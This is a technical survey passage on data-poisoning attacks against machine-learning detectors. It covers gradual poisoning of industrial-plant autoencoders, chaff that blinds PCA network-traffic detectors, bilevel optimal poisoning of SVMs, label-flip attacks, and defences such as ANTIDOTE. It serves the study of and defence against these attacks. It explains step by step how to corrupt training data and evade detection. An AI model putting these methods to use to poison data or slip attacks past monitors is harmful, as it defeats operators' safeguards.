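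In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Bhargava later estimated the expected minimum number of points an attacker needs against three other common detectors. DBSCAN looks for isolated points outside dense groups, LOF compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and one-class support vector machines draw a boundary around most of the data. Bhargava checked the estimates against actual anomalies in standard test sets, and also developed a way to detect the gradual shift caused by poisoning. This method worked, but made the detectors worse at finding anomalies.

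### Neural detectors in industrial plants

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests gradual poisoning on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment. In a water treatment plant, for example, sensors report the level in each tank to a controller, which opens and closes valves. A detector checks the same readings for signs of an attack. An attacker who makes a sensor report a low level in a full tank can cause the tank to overflow, but the detector should flag the reading because it doesn't fit the others.

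Kravchik and colleagues' main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar patterns accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The operator regularly retrains the detector on new readings that did not trigger an alarm. The researchers assumed that the attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector's design, but cannot send different readings to the controller and the detector.

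Their simpler attack closely resembles dragging a centroid. It starts with a normal signal and moves it up to halfway towards the false signal that the attacker wants to send. If the altered signal triggers an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller change. Otherwise, the signal becomes training data and the attacker continues from there. They also tested a more elaborate method, which calculates how each change to the poison would alter the retrained network and therefore its error on the final attack.

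Kloft and Laskov's bound on the attacker's share offers no obvious protection here, because the attacker determines everything the compromised sensor reports, leaving no honest readings from it to pull the model back. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any attack, as with a fixed-window centroid detector when the attacker controls all the training data.

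They then used recorded data to try to hide seven attacks modelled on ones carried out at a water treatment testbed in Singapore. For three of the attacks, they set a stricter alarm threshold than usual. Against a detector that processed two successive readings at a time, the simpler method hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 poisoned sequences, each covering at least one full cycle of the signal. Against a detector that processed 30 readings, it failed to hide one attack and needed 5 to 39 sequences for the others. The more elaborate method hid fewer of the attacks.

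Recorded data cannot show how a plant would respond to the poison, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers often use to test control systems. The attacker wanted to force a shutdown without being noticed. This was much harder than with recorded data, because the plant's controllers reacted to each false reading, which changed other readings that the detector monitored. The poison could also shut the plant down too early. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the plant would react and another to predict whether it would shut down, and had the attacker wait for a suitable moment.

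All four simulated attacks succeeded, after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. Three caused no alarms. The fourth caused 71, compared with 349 without poisoning, but only just before the shutdown, too late to help the operator. The attacker needed extensive access to the simulator to prepare the attacks, and a real attacker could not easily practise on someone else's plant.

The attacker's knowledge of the detector also matters. Kravchik and colleagues prepared poison on one autoencoder and tried it on others trained with different methods. Of 16 cases in which the poison worked on the original, it also worked in 13 with one alternative method and in 9 with another. (The text of the paper gives success rates of 40% and 28%, apparently because it counts each of the 16 cases twice.) But the poison failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, which has a different internal structure. It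 reduced that network's error on the attack by a similar amount, but not enough to prevent an alarm.

Operators can make poisoning harder by lowering the alarm threshold or having the detector examine longer sequences. On the Singapore data, longer sequences reduced the overall detection score by only about 2%. Kravchik and colleagues tried running two autoencoders, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and raising an alarm if either detected an anomaly. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to mislead the first alone and 5 to mislead the second alone, but 62 to mislead both.

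## How can added traffic make a network-wide detector miss an attack?

The centroid detector treats a deviation of a given size the same in every direction. Other detectors also learn how the data usually varies, and don't flag changes that follow that pattern, even large ones. An attacker can poison such a detector without moving its centre, by making a new kind of variation look usual. The Berkeley group tested this on a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004). It monitors backbone networks, which carry internet traffic between cities.

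### Normal traffic and the residual

A backbone network connects a small number of sites where customers join it. Traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another is called a flow, and it adds to the volume on every link along its route. A denial-of-service attack floods a target with junk traffic, which produces a sudden spike in one or more flows. Measuring every flow separately was impractical for many operators, so Lakhina and colleagues used only the total volume on each link, which operators already recorded. But a spike that is obvious in its own flow can be almost invisible on a busy link that carries many others.

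They got around this by looking at all the links together, so that each time slot on a network with 41 links is a point in 41 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each link's average and then finds the direction in which the points vary most. This is the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises

‖*Yv*‖

where *Y* is a table with a row for each time slot and a column for each link. PCA then finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On the European network of the operator Sprint and on Abilene, a backbone for American universities, three or four directions accounted for most of the variation. The first two followed the daily rise and fall in use.

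Lakhina and colleagues counted the first four directions as normal. If *C* is the projection onto these directions, the detector can split any new measurement *y* into two parts:

*y* = *Cy* + (*I* − *C*)*y*

The first part is the variation that the normal directions explain, and the second is the residual. The detector raises an alarm if the length of the residual exceeds a threshold δ. A formula called the Q-statistic gives the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. It uses the amount of variation in the remaining directions and assumes that the data are roughly Gaussian.

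To test the detector, Lakhina and colleagues inserted large artificial spikes into every flow at every time of day. It caught 93% of them on the Sprint network and 90% on Abilene. They also gave a condition under which it is certain to catch a spike of size *f*:

*f* > 2δ / ‖(*I* − *C*)*u*‖

Here *u* is a unit vector for the links that the flow uses. The denominator is the fraction of the spike's length that ends up in the residual. If that fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a spike has to be three times as large before the detector is guaranteed to catch it. If it falls to zero, the detector cannot detect a spike of any size in that flow.

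Lakhina and colleagues thought the last case very unlikely, because the flow would have to line up perfectly with the normal directions. But they expected spikes to be harder to detect in flows that vary a lot, since the normal directions tend to follow those flows. This view is reasonable when nobody manipulates the traffic, but an attacker can make a flow vary more.

### An example with two links

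Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with variance 9 on link 1 and variance 1 on link 2, and the detector uses one normal direction. With PCA, that direction lies along link 1. If an attack then adds 12 units of traffic to link 2, all 12 end up in the residual, which normally has a standard deviation of 1, so the detector raises an alarm.

The attacker can prevent this by sending chaff over link 2 while the detector is collecting its training data. A steady stream of chaff would achieve nothing, because PCA subtracts the average, so the amount has to vary. The attacker might toss a coin in each time slot and send either nothing or *m* units. This chaff has a variance of *m*²/4. Since it is independent of the existing traffic, the variances add up:

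variance on link 2 = 1 + *m*²/4

Once the chaff's variance exceeds 8, link 2 varies more than link 1 and becomes the normal direction. This happens when *m* is just over 5.7, which adds about 2.8 units of traffic on average. An attack on link 2 then leaves no residual, however large it is.

Smaller amounts of chaff also help the attacker. If the chaff has a variance of 3, link 1 remains the normal direction, but the variance of the residual rises from 1 to 4. The detector sets its threshold from this residual, so the threshold and the size of attack that goes unnoticed both double.

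An attacker who can observe link 2 needs less chaff. If the chaff rises and falls in proportion to the existing traffic, their standard deviations add, whereas with random chaff only the variances add. Link 2's standard deviation is 1 and must exceed 3, so the chaff needs a standard deviation of just over 2. Its variance is then just over 4, about half of what random chaff requires.

### Chaff on the Abilene network

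*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) compared random chaff with chaff that follows existing traffic, using recorded data from the Abilene network. Abilene had 12 sites and 15 two-way links. Counting each direction separately and adding an incoming and an outgoing link for every site gives 54 virtual links. The data contained 2,016 measurements a week, each a five-minute average.

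The attacker controls one site and plans a denial-of-service attack along a flow that starts there. Throughout the week before the attack, the site sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow, so it reaches every link the attack will use. The detector then learns its four normal directions from that week's traffic.

The random method, called Scaled Bernoulli, is the coin toss from the two-link example. The other method, Add-More-If-Bigger, bases the amount of chaff on how much traffic enters the network at the compromised site:

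chaff at time *t* = (traffic at time *t* − average traffic)^θ

The exponent θ controls the strength of the attack. An attacker cannot send negative traffic, so presumably the site sends no chaff when traffic is below average.

Add-More-If-Bigger was the more effective of the two, as the two-link calculation would suggest:

| Average increase in traffic on the poisoned links | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
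| None | 4% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 24% |

The increases are small and affect only the links along one flow. However, the detector still caught about three quarters of the attacks at the highest level in the table. It also checks every five-minute slot separately, so it has six chances to catch an attack that lasts half an hour. If these chances were independent, an attack that escaped notice 24% of the time in one slot would escape in all six about once in 5,000 attempts. The true figure must be higher, because the attack follows the same route and the detector uses the same model in every slot, but the chance that a long attack passes entirely unnoticed is probably below 24%.

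Rubinstein and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had compromised a site on the backbone, which is more access than a spammer needs. Customers who connect at that site could perhaps send similar chaff if they had enough machines, but they might not be able to see how much traffic others were sending.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that adding normal directions to keep chaff from displacing the legitimate ones did not help. Chaff that varies enough to enter the first four directions will also enter the first six or eight, and each additional normal direction leaves less of any attack in the residual.

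Rubinstein's later dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports that adding 10% more traffic increased missed attacks sevenfold, whereas the 2008 abstract reports a sixfold increase. The difference may not mean much, because the ratio depends heavily on the small percentage of attacks missed without poisoning. If 24% were missed after poisoning, a starting rate of 3.4% instead of 4% would turn a sixfold increase into a sevenfold one. The group had also extended its experiments by then, and Nelson's dissertation compared detectors over 24 weeks of Abilene traffic.

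### Poisoning over several weeks

An attacker who suddenly adds 10% more traffic may set off alarms during the week of poisoning. If the operator removes the flagged time slots before retraining, much of the chaff is removed with them. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore also tried increasing the chaff gradually, which they called a Boiling Frog attack after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water getting hotter. This resembles dragging a centroid, except that each week's chaff shifts the normal directions instead of the centre.

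When traffic grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks, by which time traffic was about 16% above its original level. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same detector, describes how an attacker can add much less chaff by poisoning over a moderately longer period.

Nelson compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed attacks rose significantly within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. Even 1% a week compounds to 68% over a year, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary growth in demand. However, the attacker has to keep control of a backbone site for all that time without anyone discovering the break-in.

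### Problems without an attacker

Researchers knew the detector was fragile before the Berkeley group poisoned it. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the original software on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Géant, a European research network. They checked many of the software's alarms by hand to see which were false.

The results depended heavily on the number of normal directions. With Géant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered the network, the share of false alarms ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% when two to six directions were used. With the traffic grouped by incoming link, going from six directions to eight raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%.

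Lakhina and colleagues had a rule for choosing how many directions to count as normal. The rule counts only those before the first direction in which some measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the average. For Géant's routers it gave two directions, which produced about three times as many false alarms as the best choice. For Abilene's routers it gave zero. Ringberg and colleagues attributed the good early results to the inventors' familiarity with the method and the data. Later papers had mostly used the same software and data, so they were not much of an independent check.

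These figures do not apply directly to the detector the Berkeley group attacked, because Ringberg and colleagues measured the variety of addresses and port numbers in the traffic, not its volume. They also could not estimate how many anomalies their detector missed, because they inspected only the ones it flagged.

On 15 November 2005, Géant suffered several outages, and in one 15-minute slot 75 of its 77 incoming links carried no traffic. The detector flagged fewer than 13% of the links, because the outages had caused so much variation that PCA included them in the normal directions. These outages were accidental, but an attacker would use chaff to produce the same effect.

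Ringberg and colleagues recommended removing large anomalies from the data before training, but warned that medium-sized ones might pass through a coarse filter and still contaminate the normal directions. Chaff has much the same effect, and an attacker can choose its size so that it passes through the filter.

### A detector that pays less attention to outliers

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence that leaves the contaminated data in the training set but reduces its influence. The defence was tested against three poisoning schemes, which differ in what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker adds random traffic, called chaff. A locally informed attacker sees the traffic entering at the compromised site and can use Add-More-If-Bigger. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic throughout the network. Nelson left some of the globally informed attacker's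 training points out of a plot of the data because they were so far from the others.

Extreme points like these have a large effect on PCA because variance depends on squared distances. A measurement ten times as far from the average as another counts a hundred times as much. ANTIDOTE replaces PCA with PCA-GRID, which looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, the median of the points' distances from their own median. A few points barely change this measure, however extreme they are. No simple formula gives the best direction for it, so the algorithm tries a grid of angles.

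In the two-link example, suppose the attacker sends 13 units of chaff in one time slot out of 20 and nothing in the others:

| | Link 1 | Link 2 before poisoning | Link 2 after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 | 9.03 |
| Median absolute deviation | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Ordinary PCA now takes link 2 as the normal direction, although the attacker has added only 0.65 units of traffic on average. PCA-GRID still picks a direction very close to link 1.

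This protection works only if the chaff affects a minority of the time slots. If the attacker sends 4.1 units in a random half of the slots, the median absolute deviation on link 2 rises to about 2.05 and overtakes that of link 1. The chaff's variance is only 4.2, about half of what is needed to mislead ordinary PCA. In this small example, the robust method is therefore easier to poison than ordinary PCA when the chaff is frequent and moderate. A real network has many more links and more normal directions, so we can't predict from this example how ANTIDOTE would perform on Abilene, but an attacker who knows about the defence may do better with a different kind of chaff.

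The second part of ANTIDOTE is a new alarm threshold. PCA chooses its directions so that as little variance as possible remains in the residual. PCA-GRID does not, and it leaves unusual points there, which can give the residuals a longer tail than the Q-statistic allows for. Nelson found that the Q-statistic would have flagged too much normal traffic when combined with PCA-GRID. ANTIDOTE instead assumes that the lengths of the residuals follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. For a false alarm rate α, the threshold is

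*c* + *b* · ln(1 / 2α)

where *c* is the centre of the distribution and *b* its spread. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this is 4.4 standard deviations above the centre, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. ANTIDOTE estimates *c* and *b* from medians as well, so that an attacker cannot raise the threshold with a few very large residuals. With ordinary PCA, the two thresholds were almost the same, so the new one matters mainly in combination with PCA-GRID.

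Nelson compared ANTIDOTE with the original detector by plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold. The two performed similarly without poisoning. With 10% chaff from Add-More-If-Bigger, the original detector became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a later book chapter on this work (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), adds that ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false-alarm rate when poisoned.

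Nelson also measured how much of an attack along each of the 144 possible flows between Abilene's 12 sites would end up in the residual. This quantity is the denominator in Lakhina and colleagues' condition. With the original detector, it was consistently low for the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, so an attacker could hide there without any poisoning. PCA-GRID removed this weakness, but both detectors remained moderately vulnerable to an attack that enters and leaves the network at Washington.

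## How can the most damaging training example be computed?

Nelson and colleagues chose words for their spam attacks by reasoning about how SpamBayes scores them, and Rubinstein and colleagues designed chaff for their network attacks by reasoning about variance. A successful attack of this kind proves that a learner is vulnerable, but another attack might do more damage. From about 2011, researchers began to write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem and have a computer search for the poisoned examples. Kloft and Laskov had already used geometry to find the best attack point for the centroid detector, which was possible because a centroid is only an average. For most classifiers, no simple formula gives the effect of one extra example on the trained model.

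### A problem inside a problem

The attacker sets aside some correctly labelled examples, called the validation set, to stand in for the data that the victim's model will face. The aim is to find the poison that makes the model do worst on them. The victim, meanwhile, trains as usual on data that includes the poison. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, write the two problems like this:

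maximise *L*(*D*_val, θ̂) over *x*_p

where θ̂ minimises ℒ(*D*_tr ∪ {(*x*_p, *y*_p)}, θ)

Here *x*_p is the poison example and *y*_p is its label, which the attacker fixes in advance. *D*_tr is the victim's training set, *D*_val is the validation set, and θ̂ is the trained model's parameters. *L* and ℒ are losses, which grow as the model's answers get worse. This optimization is a bilevel problem. The poison appears only in the second line and affects the validation loss only by changing θ̂, so the attacker has to solve the victim's training problem to find out what a poison example does.

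Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, by least squares. The clean data are the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which give a slope of 1. The attacker can add one point (*x*, −1) and choose *x*. The slope then becomes

*w* = (2 − *x*) / (2 + *x*²)

| Position of the poison, *x* | Slope | Squared error on each clean point |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| −0.45 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
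| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4.45 | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| 10 | −0.08 | 1.16 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.02 |

The most damaging position is *x* = 2 + √6, or about 4.45. A point much further out, such as (100, −1), pulls harder on the line but does less damage, because a nearly flat line from the origin already fits it. Someone designing the attack by hand might well have chosen the farthest point available.

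### Which way to move the poison

With one number to choose, the attacker can simply try many values. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and retraining the model after a small change to each one would be slow. The attacker can avoid this because a trained model satisfies an equation. At the minimum, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters is zero. For the line, this condition is

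*w*(2 + *x*²) − (2 − *x*) = 0

It has to hold wherever the poison is, so the attacker can differentiate it with respect to *x* and solve for the change in the slope:

d*w*/d*x* = −(1 + 2*xw*) / (2 + *x*²)

At *x* = 1, where *w* is 1/3, this gives −5/9. The attacker can therefore estimate, without retraining, that moving the poison 0.1 to the right will lower the slope by about 0.056. The actual change after retraining is 0.053.

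The same method works with many parameters. If *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, then

dθ̂/d*x*_p = −*H*⁻¹ · ∂²ℒ/∂θ∂*x*_p

Multiplying this by the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the parameters gives the gradient, the direction in which moving the poison increases the damage fastest. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step in that direction, retrains the model and recalculates the gradient. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) justify this gradient calculation with the implicit function theorem, which requires the optimality conditions to be smooth and the matrix to be invertible.

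Following the gradient does not always lead to the best poison. If the attacker copies the clean point (1, 1), changes its *y* value to −1 and moves it uphill, the point ends up at *x* = 4.45. If the attacker starts at *x* = −0.2, the search stops at −0.45, where the poison does almost no harm. From *x* = −2, the point keeps moving left forever, and the slope never falls below 0. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always finds the best solution.

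### One poisoned image against a support vector machine

In their 2012 paper, Biggio and colleagues worked out this gradient for support vector machines. Such a classifier scores an input *x* as

*f*(*x*) = Σ α_j *y*_j *K*(*x*_j, *x*) + *b*

and decides by the sign. The sum runs over the training examples, whose labels *y*_j are 1 or −1. The kernel *K* measures how similar two inputs are, *b* is a constant, and α_j is the weight that training gives to example *j*. An example well outside the margin on its correct side has weight 0, so moving it slightly changes nothing. An example exactly on the margin has a weight between 0 and a maximum *C*, and one inside the margin or on the wrong side has weight *C*.

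When the poison moves slightly, the weights of the examples on the margin and the constant *b* have to change so that those examples stay on the margin. The weights must also continue to satisfy Σ α_j *y*_j = 0. Differentiating these two conditions gives

*Q*_ss · ∂α + *y*_s · ∂*b* + α_c · ∂*Q*_sc = 0

*y*_sᵀ · ∂α = 0

where *Q*_ss contains the kernel values between the examples on the margin, each multiplied by the two examples' labels, and *Q*_sc contains the same for those examples and the poison. *y*_s lists the labels of the examples on the margin, and α_c is the poison's own weight. These are ordinary linear equations for the unknown changes ∂α and ∂*b*. The attack then proceeds as follows:

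1. Train the classifier on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
3. Update the classifier with this poison included.
4. Calculate the gradient of the validation loss and move the poison a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss hardly increases.

The steps must be small because the equations hold only while no example moves onto or off the margin. The starting point also matters, because if the poison ends up well outside the margin on the side that matches its label, its weight and the gradient are both 0 and the attack stalls. The search maximises the hinge loss, which measures how far each validation example falls short of the correct side of the margin, rather than the number of errors, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

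Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with classifiers that told 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each classifier learned from 100 images, and the attacker used 500 others for validation. In the runs they chose as examples, one poisoned image raised the error on about 4,000 test images from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The search started from an image with a flipped label, so the lower figures already include the effect of one random label flip, and most of the damage came from altering the pixels. For example, the attack straightened the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 and added a round smear around the edge of a 4 labelled as a 0.

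The poison image made up about 1% of the final training set, the same share as in the headline result for SpamBayes, and here it was no larger than any other example. But 100 images are very few for a classifier with 784 pixel weights, and a single image would have much less influence among thousands. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack with different random training sets and more poison, the error rose steadily with the fraction of poison but varied widely between runs.

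### What the kernel changes

A linear kernel gives the classifier a straight boundary, while a nonlinear kernel allows a curved one. An example of a nonlinear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), whose value falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. The curved boundary is still flat in a feature space with many more dimensions, but many points in that space correspond to no actual input. According to Biggio and colleagues, earlier attacks on nonlinear methods, including Kloft and Laskov's, could construct poison only in the feature space. The 2012 attack depends on the poison only through the derivatives of the kernel values, so the attacker can change an actual input, such as the pixels of an image.

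They demonstrated this on artificial data with two numbers per example. With the linear kernel, the validation loss kept growing as the poison moved outwards, so they had to confine it to a box, and it ended up in a corner. In the least-squares example, the worst position was instead at a moderate distance. With the RBF kernel, the poison stopped at a good local maximum inside the area they examined. The digit experiments used only the linear kernel, so the evidence for nonlinear classifiers was limited to this small artificial example.

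### Choosing which labels to flip

Some attackers, such as paid workers on a crowdsourcing site, can change the labels but not the examples. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied this attack in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), using heuristics to choose which labels to flip. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated the attack as a bilevel problem in which the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels.

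A label is either flipped or not, so it has no gradient. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Instead, they looked for flipped labels that disagree strongly with the original classifier but agree with a classifier retrained on them. Their algorithm, ALFA, temporarily allows fractional flips and alternates between two easier problems, training a classifier with the current flips and choosing the best flips for that classifier. After 5 to 10 rounds, it flips the labels with the largest fractions, up to the attacker's limit. This took about three seconds for 300 examples.

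They compared ALFA with random flips and two simple rules, which flip the labels of the examples nearest the decision boundary or farthest from it. The table shows how many labels each method had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing, averaged over the results they report for ten data sets with 200 training examples each.

| Method | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 71% | 63% |
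| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| ALFA | 27% | 11% |

Mislabelling examples near the boundary does little harm, since the classifier is built to tolerate errors there. With the RBF kernel, ALFA was clearly the best method on all ten data sets. But with the linear kernel, flipping the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary took fewer flips than ALFA on four data sets and the same number on a fifth. These results contradict Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's claim that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other methods with both kernels.

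The RBF figures also depend on the small training sets. ALFA needed to flip 8% of the labels on average with 100 examples, and 13% with 300. On one data set it needed to flip only 2.2% of 200 labels, but the error there was never below 35% in the plots, so the classifier was already poor. The two groups later worked together on label flips in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014), which again defined an optimal attack and then used heuristics to keep the computation manageable.

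### Machine teaching

Not every attacker wants as many errors as possible. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and the model it should learn. The original purpose was education, with a human student as the learner. Mei and Zhu pointed out that a poisoner faces the same problem. The attacker has a model in mind and wants the victim to learn it from data that looks almost unchanged. They therefore had the attacker minimise the sum of two quantities:

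*R*(θ̂) + *E*(*D*, *D*₀)

The risk *R* measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and the effort *E* measures how much the poisoned data *D* differ from the original data *D*₀. The victim's training is still the inner problem. This version can adjust the whole training set at once, whereas Biggio and colleagues' attack added one point at a time.

Mei and Zhu invented three attackers. One altered data on 1,600 wines so that a support vector machine would judge quality almost entirely by alcohol content. Another altered 4,601 emails so that a spam filter would ignore the word "credit". Both attacks brought the risk to zero, with an effort of 370 for the wines and 232 for the emails. Simpler methods needed 515 and 390, but they were fairly weak baselines. The attackers could also edit the features of every training example, while someone who can only send mail to a filter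 has far less access.

The remaining attacker wanted to hide a warming trend. The number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year fell over the twentieth century, with a fitted trend of −0.1 days per year. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters almost every year slightly, with the largest changes, about 5 days, at either end of the century. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, adding roughly 170 days of ice, which anyone who looked at the chart would notice. The best attack depends heavily on how the attacker measures effort, and a convenient formula may not reflect what makes real tampering conspicuous. Mei and Zhu suggested that analysts use such calculations to decide which training data to inspect.

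In *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2015), Mei and Zhu applied the method to topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. These models learn without labels, and people use the topics to see what a large collection of text is about. The attacker makes small changes to the collection so that the user sees topics the attacker has chosen. Mei and Zhu could again guarantee only a local optimum. The same year, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues derived poisoning gradients for LASSO and ridge regression, two methods used in feature selection.

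### From a computed point to a real file

After computing the most damaging values for a training example, the attacker still has to build a real input that produces them. This is easy for an image, because a list of 784 pixel values can be saved directly as one. For an email filter, the attacker has to write a message that produces the computed word counts or similar measurements. Kloft and Laskov's attacker had the same difficulty with web requests and could only approximate the best point. Biggio and colleagues called building such inputs an open problem in 2012. They also acknowledged that their attacker chose the poison's label, which a spammer usually cannot do. Computed attacks may therefore make the danger look much greater than it is when poison is hard to construct.

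The assumption that the attacker knows the training data may matter less. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues in which poisoned examples prepared against a substitute classifier badly damaged the real one when the two were similarly complex.

### Is the optimisation necessary?

Cinà and colleagues, who included Biggio and Roli, questioned whether attacking a linear classifier requires a bilevel search. Their attack finds where examples of one class are densest and puts poison there with the other class's label. They built each poison image as a weighted combination of real ones, so they chose only 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values. The attacker never has to retrain the victim's model and needs only surrogate data.

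In an artificial two-dimensional example, this attack places the poison far from where the bilevel search puts it. But in tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy about as much as the older attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier could fit its training data closely. It was also much faster. The table gives the time needed to produce enough poison to make up 20% of the final training set.

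| Classifier and task | Bilevel search | Density method |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 123 to 168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits | 261 to 460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 1.8 to 4.9 hours | 7 to 9 seconds |

This agrees with the label-flip results, where a simple rule matched ALFA on linear classifiers but not on those with an RBF kernel. It does not prove that the density method finds the most damaging poison, because the bilevel attacks may have stopped at local optima. A 20% share is also a lot for many attackers to supply. Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers for future work.

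### Lowering the accuracy of neural networks

Neural networks make the calculation much harder. The matrix *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A network's training loss also has many minima, so the optimality conditions do not determine a single trained model. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues used an approximation that avoids the inversion, but they applied it only to small networks.

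*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) introduced a faster method that produces thousands of poisoned examples in a single pass. The poisoned images looked like ordinary ones and did much more damage than earlier attacks. Lu and colleagues conceded that they had wanted the loss of accuracy to be far larger than the poisoning fraction, and it was not. In the 2012 digit experiment, by contrast, about 1% poison raised the error by more than 10 percentage points.

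A follow-up paper, *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, described existing attacks as "relatively ineffective" against modern architectures. It gives a way to calculate the poisoning fraction that an attack on a particular model must exceed to be effective. Researchers have since made such attacks on image classifiers roughly ten times stronger by calculating gradients through the whole training process, so the earlier attacks were weak partly because the methods used to search for damaging examples were weak.

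*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2025) reports attacks that reduced neural networks to chance accuracy. The attacker starts with a harmful update to the network's parameters and reconstructs training examples that would cause it. However, this attacker can intervene at every step of training, while someone who plants files in a data set has to choose them before training starts. Researchers also still use label flips, which are much simpler, to test models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses them to measure general loss of accuracy. It also tests backdoor attacks, which leave a model's ordinary accuracy largely intact and cause errors only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

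## Is feature selection secure against poisoned training data?

Many security systems use their training data both to learn how to classify files or messages and to choose which features to look at, a step called feature selection. An attacker who poisons the data may be able to make the system drop useful features or keep useless ones.

### Why detectors select features

A PDF file consists of objects, each with a keyword for its type and a stream of data. The keyword /PageLayout, for example, belongs to an object that describes the layout of a page. Criminals like the format because a PDF can carry Flash, JavaScript and executable code. Some detectors ignore the data streams and only count how often each keyword occurs. But there are many keywords, as there are many words in email, and most are of little use for judging whether a file is malicious.

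A classifier with many features and few examples tends to learn coincidences, such as a rare word that happened to occur only in spam. Dropping weak features reduces this risk, speeds up the classifier and makes its decisions easier to explain. The classifier may also stay nearly as accurate. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) cut a spam filter's vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 without losing much accuracy in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, first published in 2015.

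There are three kinds of selection method:

- Filter methods give each feature a score without training the classifier. The score may be the feature's mutual information with the label, which measures how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the label.
- Wrapper methods train the classifier on different sets of features and compare the results. Forward selection, for instance, starts with no features and keeps adding the one that helps most. Choosing 30 features out of 114 in this way means training at least 2,985 classifiers.
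- Embedded methods select features as part of training, so the designer doesn't have to train a new classifier for every candidate set.

### How LASSO sets weights to zero

Xiao and colleagues attacked three embedded methods: LASSO (the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), ridge regression and the elastic net. All three fit a linear function *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b* to labels of 1 for malicious and −1 for harmless files. They choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

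(1/*n*) Σ ½(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² + λΩ(*w*)

The sum measures how badly the function fits the *n* training files. The penalty Ω discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength.

| Method | Penalty Ω(*w*) |
|---|---|
| LASSO | Σ \|*w*_k\| |
| Ridge regression | ½ Σ *w*_k² |
| Elastic net | ρ Σ \|*w*_k\| + (1 − ρ) ½ Σ *w*_k², with ρ between 0 and 1 |

The most direct penalty would be the number of features with nonzero weights, but that makes the problem NP-hard. LASSO's penalty is the closest substitute that keeps the problem convex, so algorithms can solve it efficiently.

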